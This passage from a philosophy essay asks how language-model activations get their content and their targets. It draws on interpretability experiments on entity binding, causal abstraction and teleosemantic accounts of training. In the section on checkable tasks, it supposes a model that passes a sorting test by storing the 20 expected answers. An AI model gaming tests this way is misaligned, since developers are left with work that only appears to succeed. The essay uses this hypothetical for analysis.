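Anyone who reads the code of Cummins's chess program can find its targets. As Cummins remarks, programmers name variables after targets, so a matrix in CURRENT_POSITION is meant to represent the current position. A trained network contains no such names. A vector of activations might be the network's record of the city where Alice lives, the city where Bob lives or a city that the text merely mentions, and the numbers in the vector don't show which.

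The lack of variable names in a trained network does not prove that it lacks intenders, the mechanisms that set targets in Cummins's theory. The chess program would make the same moves if every variable name were replaced with a memory address. An investigator could work out what each address was for by changing its contents and watching how the program played. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on language models.

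### Where an intender might be

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each token of the text and updates these vectors at every layer. Part of each update is *attention*, which brings information from earlier tokens' vectors into each token's vector. The model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token.

The simplest counterpart of a variable is a *token position*. In "Alice lives in Paris", the vector at "Paris" may be about Alice's home because of its position in the text. If so, moving the vector to the end of "Bob lives in" should make the model treat Paris as Bob's home.

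Content and target could also occupy different *subspaces*, which are limited sets of directions in the activation space. Some directions at the word "Paris" might encode the city, while others encode a tag that links the city to Alice. Changing only the tag should then make the model assign Paris to someone else, and an equally large change in a random direction should have no effect.

The target might also depend on a later component that reads the vector, such as a part of the attention mechanism that looks up people's homes. To test this, an experimenter would alter the component and leave the vector unchanged. If the target depends on that component, the model should stop using the vector to answer questions about Alice's home, though other components could still detect that the text mentions Paris.

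Strictly, a token position or subspace in a transformer is like the variable CURRENT_POSITION, and the intender is whatever fills the variable. Earlier layers fill the position or subspace with a vector, but they can make Alice's home the vector's target only if later layers use what is stored there as information about Alice's home. Changing a stored vector and observing the model's answers mainly shows how the later layers use it.

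### The copying test

Suppose a model reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok." In a separate run, it reads "Carol lives in Rome. Dan lives in Lima." An experimenter saves the vector at "Rome", puts it in place of the vector at "Paris" in the first run, and asks where Alice lives.

If the model answers "Rome", the vector has apparently kept its content, Rome, and acquired a new target, the city that the first text gives as Alice's home. That city is Paris, so this application of the vector is an error, although the same vector was correct in the run about Carol.

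The answer "Paris" would mean that the model gets Alice's city from somewhere other than the moved vector. If the model had no answer for Alice but placed Carol in Rome, the vector would have kept its old target. An unrelated city would suggest that the move had changed or destroyed the vector's content. In every case the model should still place Bob in Bangkok, because his part of the text is unchanged.

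The experimenter can also leave the cities alone and change the tags. Suppose each vector has only two numbers:

| Word | Who or where | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 6 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 2 | 1 |

The model determines where a person lives by matching the person's tag to a city's tag. If the experimenter adds 1 to Paris's tag and subtracts 1 from Bangkok's, the model will place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. If the experimenter also swaps Alice's and Bob's tags, the original pairs match again and the model answers correctly.

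### How language models link people to places

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found something close to this in LLaMA-30b, a language model with about 30 billion weights. In their main texts, one person lives in the capital of one country and a second person lives in the capital of another, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

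They first copied vectors between texts. When they replaced the vector for the first country, the model gave the new country's capital for the first person and the usual answer for the second. When they replaced the vectors for both the first person and the first country, the model answered correctly for the new name and had no clear preference when asked about the old name.

They then tested whether each vector is a sum of two parts:

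vector for country *a* in pair *k* = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

Here *f*(*a*) depends only on the country, and *b*(*k*) is a tag for the pair. To isolate the tags, they subtracted vectors for countries in the first pair from vectors for countries in the second, then averaged the differences over 500 samples so that the particular countries would cancel out. Adding this average to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. They did the same for the people. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original text.

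| Change to the vectors | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

The most informative result is that swapping both restored the original answers. If the swaps had simply damaged the vectors, a second swap should have made the answers worse.

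Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's information about each token's position, gradually moving the two people's vectors past each other. The answers hardly changed, which is evidence that a subspace, rather than token position, is the intender in this task.

The tags were not specific to homes, either. In a version with three people, removing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance, which is one in three. Adding tags from the same task raised it to 88 per cent, tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71 per cent, and tags from a task with short biographies raised it to only 47 per cent. In a question-answering task, the model linked its pairs by a different method, so tags of this kind are common but not universal.

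*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to texts with several relations. Varying the model's activations along two directions changed its preferred answer in a grid pattern. Each cell corresponded to one entity and one relation, and the preference for that cell's answer faded smoothly towards the cell's edges. A point in the grid therefore works like an address, such as "second person, third relation". This resembles Cummins's nested intenders, which generate many targets from a few parts.

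Some networks do not keep these factors apart. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Swapping the tags produced the swapped answer every time, both in a transformer and in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network with no attention and no separate vector for each token. A network can evidently have something like a target tag without token positions to store it in.

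The training data mattered more. When each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, swapping the tags worked 44 per cent of the time. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it worked 23 per cent of the time. Li and Webb conclude that varied data pushes networks towards abstract tags because it makes shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful. Content and target may still be separable in the networks with low rates, which might keep track of the pairs in a way that an average difference between vectors fails to capture. But researchers need to check for the separation in each network.

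### When the pointers disagree

Two or three pairs make an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models have several ways of picking out the pair they need. In a short version of their experiment, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In another run, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The experimenter copies the vector at the end of the second question into the first run, at a layer where the model has not yet fetched the answer. The new answer shows what the vector carried:

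| Answer | What the copied vector picked out |
|---|---|
| Jam | The second pair in the list |
| Ale | The pair that contains Ann |
| Pie | The word "pie" itself |
| Tea | Nothing that affected the answer |

All three kinds of pointer appeared across nine models. Position determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of a long list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. A formula that combined the three pointers predicted one model's probabilities with an average score of 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 for treating all the candidates as equally likely.

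The answer "pie" is ambiguous evidence, because the copied vector might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the first text. When they copied the vector at the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the first text had no match for the pointer. When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model answered "cod". The same token position holds a pointer at one layer and an answer at the next, so we can't call a position an intender without also specifying the layer.

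In ordinary text the three pointers point to the same thing, so it makes no difference which of them we say sets the target. The experiment makes them point to different things, and the model's answers then reflect a mixture. The vector in the altered run may have no single target. This would not undermine the distinction between content and target in ordinary runs, but it would mean that an intender in a language model may be several overlapping mechanisms, with no single variable corresponding to CURRENT_POSITION.

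### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

The copying test relies on a guess about what the network is doing, for instance that it looks up a city by its tag. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain what would make such a guess right. They treat both the network and the guess as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables.

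Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The question is whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched, so the answer is "yes" for two circles and two squares, and also for two mismatched pairs. A simple causal model *M* for this task has three steps:

1. Set *B*₁ to 1 if the first pair matches, and otherwise to 0.
2. Set *B*₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and otherwise to 0.
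3. Answer "yes" if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

A network *N* realises *M* if changing the network and then translating the result into the terms of *M* always gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in *M*:

τ(Run(*N*ᵢ)) = Run(*M*_ω(i))

*N*ᵢ is the network after an intervention *i*, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function τ translates states of the network into values in *M*, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on *M*. *M* is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates, τ(Run(*N*ᵢ)) matches the values *M* takes under the intervention ω(*i*).

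In one hand-built network, two units respond to the first pair of inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One has the activation max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). The activations are equal only when the inputs are equal, so equal activations correspond to *B*₁ = 1. The copying test therefore gives an exact prediction. If an experimenter copies both activations from a run with a matching first pair into a run with a mismatched one, the network's answer should change just as *M*'s answer would if she set *B*₁ to 1.

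Variables are harder to locate in trained networks. In earlier work, Geiger's team could not match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to any sets of individual units in a network that had learned this task. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, which is another reason to look for intenders in subspaces.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any translation between a network and an algorithm is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task realises every algorithm for it that is small enough to fit. This is close to Newman's objection that a bare claim about structure is almost empty. One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues lean towards allowing any translation but requiring more of a good explanation, above all that it predict how the network will handle new cases. For example, a child who solves the task with *M* should also manage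 pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down.

### When the match is nearly perfect

Suppose a network follows *M* except when the second pair is a square and a diamond. In that case, it enters the state it normally enters for matching shapes and gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues say it is natural to describe this as misrepresentation. Strictly, though, the network realises a slightly different model from *M*. In that model, *B*₂ is 1 for matching shapes and also for a square with a diamond, so the state is correct.

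This is the horse-or-cow problem again, and copying experiments can't solve it, because the odd model predicts their results better than *M* does. The paper concludes that an intermediate state can misrepresent only if we may prefer a causal model that fits less exactly than another.

The paper offers two possible reasons for such a preference. First, the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make *M* an ideal that the network moves towards. Second, *M* is simpler, and simpler models may predict more. The first reason seems stronger because it rests on something in the system. Simplicity could just reflect what investigators find convenient, as Egan would expect, though the paper also cites evidence that trained networks themselves tend to settle on compact solutions.

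Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, look for error in the task or in the format of the information. They note that carrying information is not enough to make error possible. Suppose a brain area responds in exactly the same way to faces and to electric sockets that look like faces. Its activity then carries reliable information about *face or socket*, and no response is mistaken. But if the area's task is to help identify other people, its response to a socket is a misrepresentation.

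The format matters when a later process can't use a difference in the activations. Suppose a unit's activation is between 2 and 3 for faces, and either below 1 or above 5 for sockets. A later unit that classifies everything above 1.5 as a face will misclassify the sockets above 5, although a unit with two thresholds would make no errors. Baker and colleagues allow that such cases may count as misrepresentation too.

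The two sources are not fully independent. The format's single threshold explains why the mistakes happen, and it also helps determine what each activation means for the later unit, which in Cummins's terms is its content. But they are mistakes only if the unit is supposed to separate faces from sockets. That assumption comes from a task, so the task supplies what Cummins calls the target.

The same paper suggests that misuse is another kind of misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift the visual scene to one side, will at first reach beside a cup. The visual system still carries good information about where the cup is, but the arm does not use it properly. Similarly, when a language model gives the wrong city for Alice, the fault could lie in the vector representing the city or in how the model uses it. To test this, the experimenter can copy in a vector for the right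 city that worked in another run. If the answer improves, the original vector was probably at fault, and if it doesn't, the fault may lie in how later layers read the vector.

### Whether moving a vector changes its content

A use theorist can object to the copying test. Geiger and colleagues hold that a state often gets its content from its causal role, which includes what produces it and what it affects. Moving the "Rome" vector changes that role. The vector may have meant *Carol lives in Rome* before the move and *Alice lives in Rome* afterwards. If so, the experiment changed the vector's content and is no evidence for a separate target.

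A direction that separates roles early in a network may not do so later. Li and Webb also trained a transformer to continue patterns. It saw an example of the form ABA or ABB and then had to complete two new tokens in the same way. They trained probes on one pattern and tested them on the other. In the early layers, a probe kept picking out the token in the same role, even where this was the wrong answer under the new pattern. In the late layers, a probe picked out the right answer, even though that token now had a different role.

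The best reply is to restrict the test to copies within the same layer. A standard transformer layer applies the same weights at every token position, so the mapping rule can stay fixed when a vector moves to another position and its target changes. Feng and Steinhardt met this condition by copying a token's vectors at all layers together, each into the matching layer. The result of copying a vector into a different layer would be much harder to interpret.

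The results are also easier to explain if content stays the same when the target changes. With 50 cities and 10 people, a model that adds a tag to a city vector needs only 50 city vectors and 10 tags to represent all 500 combinations. If each combination had its own content, there would be no reason to expect a tag estimated from some names to work for others, let alone for coloured shapes.

A critic could accept all this and still say that the tag is part of the content, just as "Alice" is part of the meaning of "Alice lives in Rome". Cummins denies that a vehicle can set its own target by describing it, but the tag doesn't seem to describe Alice. It links her to a city only because her vector has a matching tag, which makes it more like a storage address than a name.

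Both sides can agree that the whole arrangement has the content *that Alice lives in Rome*, and that the city and the person can vary separately. Calling the person's side a target adds the claim that the city has to match something. The experiments use the city given in the text as the standard, without showing that this is the right standard rather than the city where Alice really lives or whatever a typical writer would put next.

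### Months on a line

The distinction also lets us ask whether a network could have avoided an error. For Cummins, an error is forced if no vehicle in the system's scheme represents the target. Imagine a network that places the months one unit apart along a single direction in its activation space, from January at 0 to December at 11. A later layer uses the distance between two activations as the number of months between them. This distance is correct for January and February, but it puts December 11 months from January, although they are adjacent in the yearly cycle.

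Moving the activations along the line can't remove the error, because no arrangement on a line gives all the right distances between months. If January is at 0 and July, six months away, is at 6, then June and August must both be at 5, since each is one month from July and five from January. But June and August are two months apart.

A network might arrange the months in a circle, using two directions, but put August too close to October. This error would be unforced, because the circle has a correct place for August. An experimenter could show this by replacing August's activation with others from the circle until the network answered correctly. *More about Error* suggests that the two kinds of error can also be distinguished by whether other knowledge can correct them. It should be able to correct an unforced error, provided it can reach the process that makes the error, but not a forced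 one.

Cummins adds that forced errors are hard to correct because a new scheme means changing the system's architecture. In a network, changing only the later layer may be enough. Suppose further training leads that layer to use the smaller of the distance *d* and 12 − *d*. December and January are then one month apart, and all the other distances are right. The twelve activations have not moved from their line, so whether the original error was forced depended on how the later layer read them.

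## What fixes the target of a network state

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, researchers counted a language model's answer as correct if it agreed with the text the model had just read. A question about the real world comes with no such text. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Poland is", and a pattern of activations halfway through the network leads it to answer "Warsaw". Even if we know the pattern has the content *Warsaw*, we can't say whether it is accurate until we know what it is supposed to match. That might be Poland's current capital, the city most people think is the capital, or the word most likely to come next in a document.

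Four kinds of fact might settle this:

- how training shaped the network
- what later components use the state for
- what task the current prompt sets
- what in the world gave rise to the training data

Philosophers have worked out the answer based on training in the most detail, and the others turn out to need some help from it.

### How a history can set a task

In Shea's theory, content depends on the tasks of the whole system. An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A robust outcome is one of the system's tasks if producing it in the past helped to create or preserve the system's disposition to produce it. Shea calls this *stabilisation* and describes three processes that can cause it.

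One process is natural selection, which favoured the frog's snapping because what it caught was usually nourishing. Another is the survival of a single organism. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This often takes it out of danger, so a bacterium tumbling today is alive partly because it tumbled before. The last is learning from feedback. In one experiment, people won 100 points for touching a screen inside one circle and lost 100 for touching inside a second, overlapping circle. The points explain why they learned to touch mostly where they would win.

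All three processes lie in the past. Shea doesn't define tasks by future benefits because almost any behaviour would help a system in some circumstances, so every system would have far too many tasks. He also argues that a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. He restricts the survival process to organisms, because otherwise a leaking gas hose that poisons anyone who comes to fix it would have the task of leaking.

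Deliberate design can also give a system a task. A robot built to find a power source and blow itself up has that task, although no process of stabilisation would favour it. But design depends on the designer's thoughts, so Shea sets it aside when he explains where content originally comes from.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Learning from feedback is the process that most resembles neural network training. Williams uses it to work out what a language model's task is, and finds that the task depends on the kind of training.

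Most language models first learn to predict the next token. Probable text is often true, but only its probability affects the weights, even when the usual continuation of a sentence is false. Williams concludes that a model with this training alone has the task of producing probable text.

Many developers then train the model further on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers use its scores to adjust the language model. The raters may look for helpful, honest and harmless answers, so they can reject an answer because it is false. Williams argues that such training can give a model the task of answering truly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

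Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear the news and nobody retrains the model. When asked for Poland's capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". This answer is an error if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to produce probable text, because most people still write "Warsaw" too.

The two tasks can push a model in opposite directions. Suppose 95 per cent of writers complete the sentence with "Warsaw" and 5 per cent with "Kraków", and the model assigns exactly these probabilities. Its average loss, using −log *p* with natural logarithms, is about 0.20. A second model, trained on news of the move, that reversed the two probabilities would have an average loss of about 2.85. More training on next-token prediction would therefore push the second model back towards "Warsaw", while a rater who knew about the move would push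 the first towards "Kraków".

The vehicle is the same before and after the change, as with the old metro map. We can also hold its content fixed, so the two verdicts differ only because we assume a different target for each. Unlike a task that a researcher stipulates, each target comes from something that happened to the network.

Williams's argument about ratings seems weaker than his argument about prediction. He argues that pre-training doesn't select for truth, because probability causes the selection and truth merely tends to accompany it. But in the later stage, the reward model's scores cause the selection, and they reflect what raters preferred. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would have preferred "Warsaw". One of Shea's own examples supports the same objection. A child learns to clap because a parent smiles, and Shea says that the clapping has the function of making the parent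 smile. By the same reasoning, a model trained on ratings would have the task of pleasing raters.

Williams could reply that raters sometimes approve an answer because it is true. If a rater looks up a country's capital and rejects the wrong city, the model's disposition to name the right one survives because that answer was correct. This reply works for questions that raters check, but not for those on which they share a mistake. A single round of training may therefore select for truth on some questions and for the raters' shared opinion on others.

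Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a more general objection. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, but a language model faces no such consequence when it gets a capital city wrong. He argues that its training history is connected with the world only through the human raters. That seems correct, but a target that depends on people can still be real. The traveller's map has today's metro as its target only because of what the traveller is doing, and he still gets out at the wrong station. The objection does show that ratings can't explain how anything came to have a target without relying on people who already had thoughts about the world.

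### Checkable tasks and tools

Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, so no rater judges the individual answers. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and it gets a reward if the program handles 20 test lists correctly. A program that sorts any list will pass, but so will one that only stores the 20 answers. If training strengthens the tendency to write programs that store the answers, then on Shea's account the model has acquired the task of passing the tests and is succeeding at it.

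The developer would call it a failure, because she wanted a program that sorts. Shea's framework can accommodate both judgements, since the developer designed the model for one outcome and the feedback stabilised another. How much this difference matters depends on the check. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs leaves much less room for it, although a model could still prove a different theorem from the one the developer intended.

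Agents that act through tools are a better case for the training-history answer. Suppose a model has to delete a temporary file and gets a reward if the file is gone. The reward depends on the state of the computer, not on the probability of the model's words or a person's opinion of them. The agent may need different commands on different machines, so the outcome is robust in Shea's sense. When the agent reads a list of files, the resulting activations have to match what is on this machine now, because a match with what such folders usually contain would often lead it to the wrong command.

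In their 2026 blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which shares its title with their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't change what the model's states are about. But some recent systems learn from camera images, joint positions and movements together. Training these systems preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

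Another question is which part of an agent has the content when the agent combines a model with memory, tools and code. An agent might write "tests passed" in a notes file and read it an hour later. If the tests have since started to fail, the note is still accurate as a record of the last run but wrong as a guide to the current state of the code. The engineers who built the agent decided what the file was for, while training determined how the model reads it, so one would have to look at both to decide which target the note has.

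Whether rewarding a model for good actions makes it keep track of its situation is an empirical question. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a preliminary test with two language models of about 3 and 7 billion weights. A simple machine with a hidden state produced messages that looked like tool output. The models read these messages and chose actions one token at a time. The prompt left out the machine's rule, and the researchers replaced its symbols with arbitrary tokens so that the models couldn't recognise a familiar puzzle. They then trained probes to read the hidden state from the models' activations.

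The researchers found no model that succeeded at the task without its activations tracking the state. This is weak evidence, because they call the test a check of whether their method transfers to language models. The design is still useful for thinking about targets, because the reward depends on the hidden state and the models' general knowledge of text helps little. A probe can show that the activations carry the state, but the link with reward is what would make the state their target.

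### One objective after another

A model trained first on text and then on ratings has two relevant histories, and the verdict on "Warsaw" depends on which one we use. Shea allows a system to have several tasks at once, even when they conflict, so his emphasis on recent history doesn't clearly support letting the most recent training decide. A male spider may approach a mate that is going to eat him, which serves reproduction but not survival. A rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, although natural selection would not favour the habit.

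On this view, "Warsaw" can succeed as a continuation of text and fail as an answer. The two verdicts are consistent because each belongs to a different explanation of what the model does. Its training on prediction explains why it is fluent, and its training on ratings explains why it answers questions instead of writing more of them.

The two histories are also hard to separate in practice. When developers train on ratings, they often include a penalty for changing the model too much. In simplified form, they maximise

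score = rating − *β* × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after pre-training, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is large, an answer that raters like only slightly better may not be worth the change. The later objective then contains the earlier one, and there may be no sharp point at which the model stopped having one task and acquired the other.

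A further difficulty arises if no rater ever saw a question about Poland. The ratings may still have stabilised a general disposition to answer factual questions truly, but this covers Poland only if the model answers questions about Poland with the same mechanism it used for the questions raters saw. If it does, the case is like a bee dance at an angle no bee has used before. If the model uses a separate mechanism for Poland, the ratings have given that mechanism no task.

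### The work a state does for later components

The tasks discussed so far belong to the whole network, but a state partway through it may have a different function. Landau and Keren stress that a state's function depends both on its origin and on how later parts of the system use it. A stronger view would be that this use alone fixes the state's target.

The best case for looking at later components comes from Williams. Suppose a model trained only on prediction is continuing a text by someone who is plainly bad at geography. The text has reached the capital of Australia, and the most probable next word is "Sydney". One way for the network to get there is to find the real capital, Canberra, and then move away from it to a mistake that such a writer would make. The network could succeed or fail at each step:

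| Inner state | Output | Inner state compared with the real capital | Output compared with probable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Accurate | Success |
| Sydney | Sydney | Error | Success |
| Canberra | Canberra | Accurate | Failure |

In the second row, the network represents the wrong capital and produces a good imitation by luck. In the third, it represents the right capital, but the later layers fail to adjust it. If every state inherited its target from the task of the whole network, the Canberra state in the first row would count as an error, even though the later layers needed that information for their own task.

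Training history can explain this if we combine it with how later components use the state. Training adjusts the weights in every layer according to their effect on the final prediction. A state that matched the real capitals would help the network predict encyclopedias and news reports, and later layers could adjust it to predict text by writers who get capitals wrong. The match between the state and the real capitals would then help explain how the network came to predict text well. Cummins's account of how functions fix targets relies on the same kind of explanation.

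Coelho Mollo and Millière give a similar example in their blog post. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict the next move. They are more tentative about pre-training than about ratings, and think the argument works best in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

The network might not contain such an inner state. Williams points out that it could go straight from "Australia" to a word that often appears near it, without any step that depends on the real capital. Then no state in the network would have the real capital as its target, and it would be wrong to say the network had made a mistake about Australia. He proposes an intervention that could distinguish the two mechanisms.

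Without a history, a state's later use is much less helpful in fixing its target. In the Kraków case, the later layers turn the Warsaw state into the word "Warsaw" in the same way before and after the capital moves. We cannot tell from their present wiring whether the state is supposed to match the capital or the city that people call the capital. Shea imagines two monkeys that come into existence by accident. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. If we consider only how the monkeys are now organised, each does what it is disposed to do, and he sees no substantial sense in which one is right and the other wrong.

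### A copy that nobody trained

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact duplicate of a person. Similarly, a random-number generator could write a file identical to the weights of a trained language model, though this is extremely unlikely. An ordinary downloaded copy presents no difficulty, because its behavior results from the original training. The accidental copy would give the same answers but has no such history.

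Shea accepts that an accidental duplicate has no content when it first appears. He thinks this is tolerable because a duplicate animal would soon acquire tasks by learning from its surroundings and surviving through its own actions. Landau and Keren suggest that his response also allows artificial systems to have content, since they too can acquire functions through learning.

The accidental copy is a harder case than the duplicate animal. If its weights are fixed, it learns nothing lasting from the questions it answers, and its survival doesn't count because it isn't an organism. It could answer questions for years without acquiring a task by any of Shea's three processes. Its users could give it a task, just as someone in another of Shea's examples could use a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating at dusk, but that task would depend on the users' purposes.

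The appeal to later components looks most attractive here. The copy's states affect its later layers just as the original's do, so it seems odd that one file could be mistaken about Poland while an identical file could not. This is less serious than it looks, because neither theory predicts any difference in how the two files behave. The theories differ over why the files are good at geography. The original is good at it because training preserved whatever helped, while the copy is good at it by luck. A theory that ties targets to this kind of explanation should therefore treat the two files differently. Someone who wants a target to help explain only what a network does next has less reason to accept that result.

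### The task in the prompt

People usually want a model to do something more specific than produce probable text or tell the truth. If a user asks for the capital of Poland in 1500, the right answer is the true one, Kraków. If she asks how most people would complete "The capital of Poland is", the right answer is "Warsaw", and it stays right if the government moves. The prompt can therefore select either of the standards in Williams's case, much as the variable M determines the target of POSITION_AFTER_M in Cummins's chess program.

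This answer works best for entirely new tasks. A user can invent four words, give examples of how to use them and ask the model to continue the pattern. Training never stabilised that task, and the weights don't change while the model works on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that such learning within a prompt may also help to connect a model's states with the world. Cojocariu reads them as saying that this learning can create temporary functions, and finds that claim even less convincing than the argument from ratings, because the whole process happens within language.

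But a prompt sets a task only for a system that is disposed to treat it as one. If a user types "What is the capital of Poland?", a model trained only on prediction may continue with "What is the capital of Hungary?", as though it were writing a quiz. This doesn't answer the user's question, but it is plausible text. It counts as an error by the model only if further training taught the model to answer questions. That training then fixes the range of possible targets, and the prompt determines which one applies.

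Misunderstood prompts are a harder case for the view that the prompt alone fixes the target. Suppose the user asks for Poland's capital in 1500, but the network looks up the present capital and answers "Warsaw". On that view, the inner state would inaccurately represent the capital in 1500. It seems better to say that the state accurately represents today's capital, and that an earlier part of the network set the wrong target. The distinction matters for repairing the model, because improving its knowledge of Polish history would not help. The network's processing must therefore fix the target of each internal state, even though the prompt determines which answer is correct.

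### Where the data came from

A different approach starts from the causes of the training text. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, divides representation in two, somewhat as Cummins does. On this account, a state's causal history determines what it is about, and its structure determines how it represents that thing. Collins uses causal history for the first role because causation links one particular thing to another, whereas a structure usually fits many things.

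Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an indirect causal connection is enough for a language model's states to be about Poland, even though the model has never been there. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, because they learned the term from others, who may have learned it the same way. A language model is a further link in this chain of testimony. Its training data was written by people who live in the world, and how they write reflects what the world is like.

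The approach works best with names. There is a Warsaw in Indiana as well as in Poland. If writers had described the two cities so similarly that a model's activations fitted both equally well, it would still be natural to say that a state formed from reports about the Polish city was about that city. Neither the state's structure nor the later layers' use of it would determine which city it was about.

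Causal origin is less helpful in determining what would make the state wrong. The text about Warsaw had many causes, including the city, its inhabitants, earlier books and the writers' own mistakes. Choosing among them raises the problem of the horse and the cow again. Williams adds that people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the occurrence of a word is a poor sign that the thing it names is nearby.

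The Kraków case is difficult here too. The training data came from a time when Warsaw was the capital, and the state fits that time perfectly. Its origin can explain why it is about Poland, but not why it should match Poland after the capital moved. That requirement comes from the model's task, which is to answer questions about the present. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't rely on causal origin alone, either. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have preserved it for doing so.

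### Whether these answers assume what they explain

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises an objection that applies to most of these proposals. Wu asks how a system that represents nothing could come to represent something, and argues that existing theories all presuppose what they need to explain. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, but locates the problem in the requirement that selected states guide what the rest of the system does. According to Wu, a system in which some states guide others is already organised to use representations, and that organisation is what needed explaining. Explaining it by an earlier process of selection raises the same question about that process. Wu makes the same charge against Shea, whose theory requires a vehicle to belong to a suitable architecture.

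One of Shea's examples suggests a reply. A simple robot moves along a line and can recharge at a power source. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with its distance from the starting point. The robot subtracts *r* from another quantity, *t*, and the difference sets the speed of its wheels:

*δ* = *t* − *r*

When *δ* reaches zero, the robot stops. At first *t* changes at random, so the robot stops in different places. When it happens to stop at the power source, recharging fixes *t* at its current value, and from then on the robot returns there whenever someone moves it.

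This history gives the robot a task, and we can describe every step without using the idea of representation. The wheels respond to *δ*, but nothing has to understand *δ* or treat it as a sign. If noise later makes *r* too large, the robot stops short of the power source, and we can explain the failure by the mismatch between *r* and the robot's real distance from the start. Wu might answer that this isn't yet representation in the demanding sense, which also requires the system's own organisation to register its failures. That would be a reason to require more than a task and a mismatch, as Gładziejewski does with his condition of detectable error, but it would not show that the account of the task was circular.

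The objection is stronger against the claim that ratings give a language model the task of telling the truth. Raters can prefer true answers only if they understand them and have beliefs about the world, so this explanation starts with systems that already represent things. It isn't circular as an account of the model's target, because the raters' beliefs don't depend on the model, but it can't fully explain how states come to have targets. The agent that gets a reward when a file disappears is closer to the robot. A person chose the reward, but the file's disappearance can affect the agent's weights without anyone having to interpret what the agent says.

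## Experiments that could tell one target from another

If a language model's activations for city names are arranged like cities on a globe, they may also match the statistics of text about cities. People often mention nearby cities together, so those statistics have much the same arrangement as the cities themselves. A good match with the globe doesn't show whether the activations are supposed to fit the globe or the text. An experimenter has to look for cases where the two differ, then test which match the network's performance depends on.

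### Colour words and colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, included a comparison that shows how hard the two are to separate. For 18 common colour words, they measured the match between activations and colours with Kendall's τ:

τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) / all comparisons

Each comparison tests whether, of two pairs of colours, the pair that looks more alike to people also has the more similar activations. When the language model BERT processed every colour word in the same set of sentences, its best layer scored 0.24, meaning its activations matched people's judgements in about 62 per cent of comparisons.

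The researchers then tried a much simpler method, recording how strongly each colour word was associated with every other word that appeared within three words of it. These word statistics scored 0.17. In a second test, they fitted a linear map from the words to the colours and subtracted the score the same method got with shuffled colours. The word statistics scored 0.71 and BERT scored 0.76.

A table of word statistics can match the colours only because of how people write about them. BERT matches them better, but its advantage could have the same source, because it picks up subtler patterns in text than the table does. Abdou and colleagues found that a colour word matched less well if it often occurred in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". This confirms that usage shapes the activations, but such phrases could also distort a state whose target was the colour.

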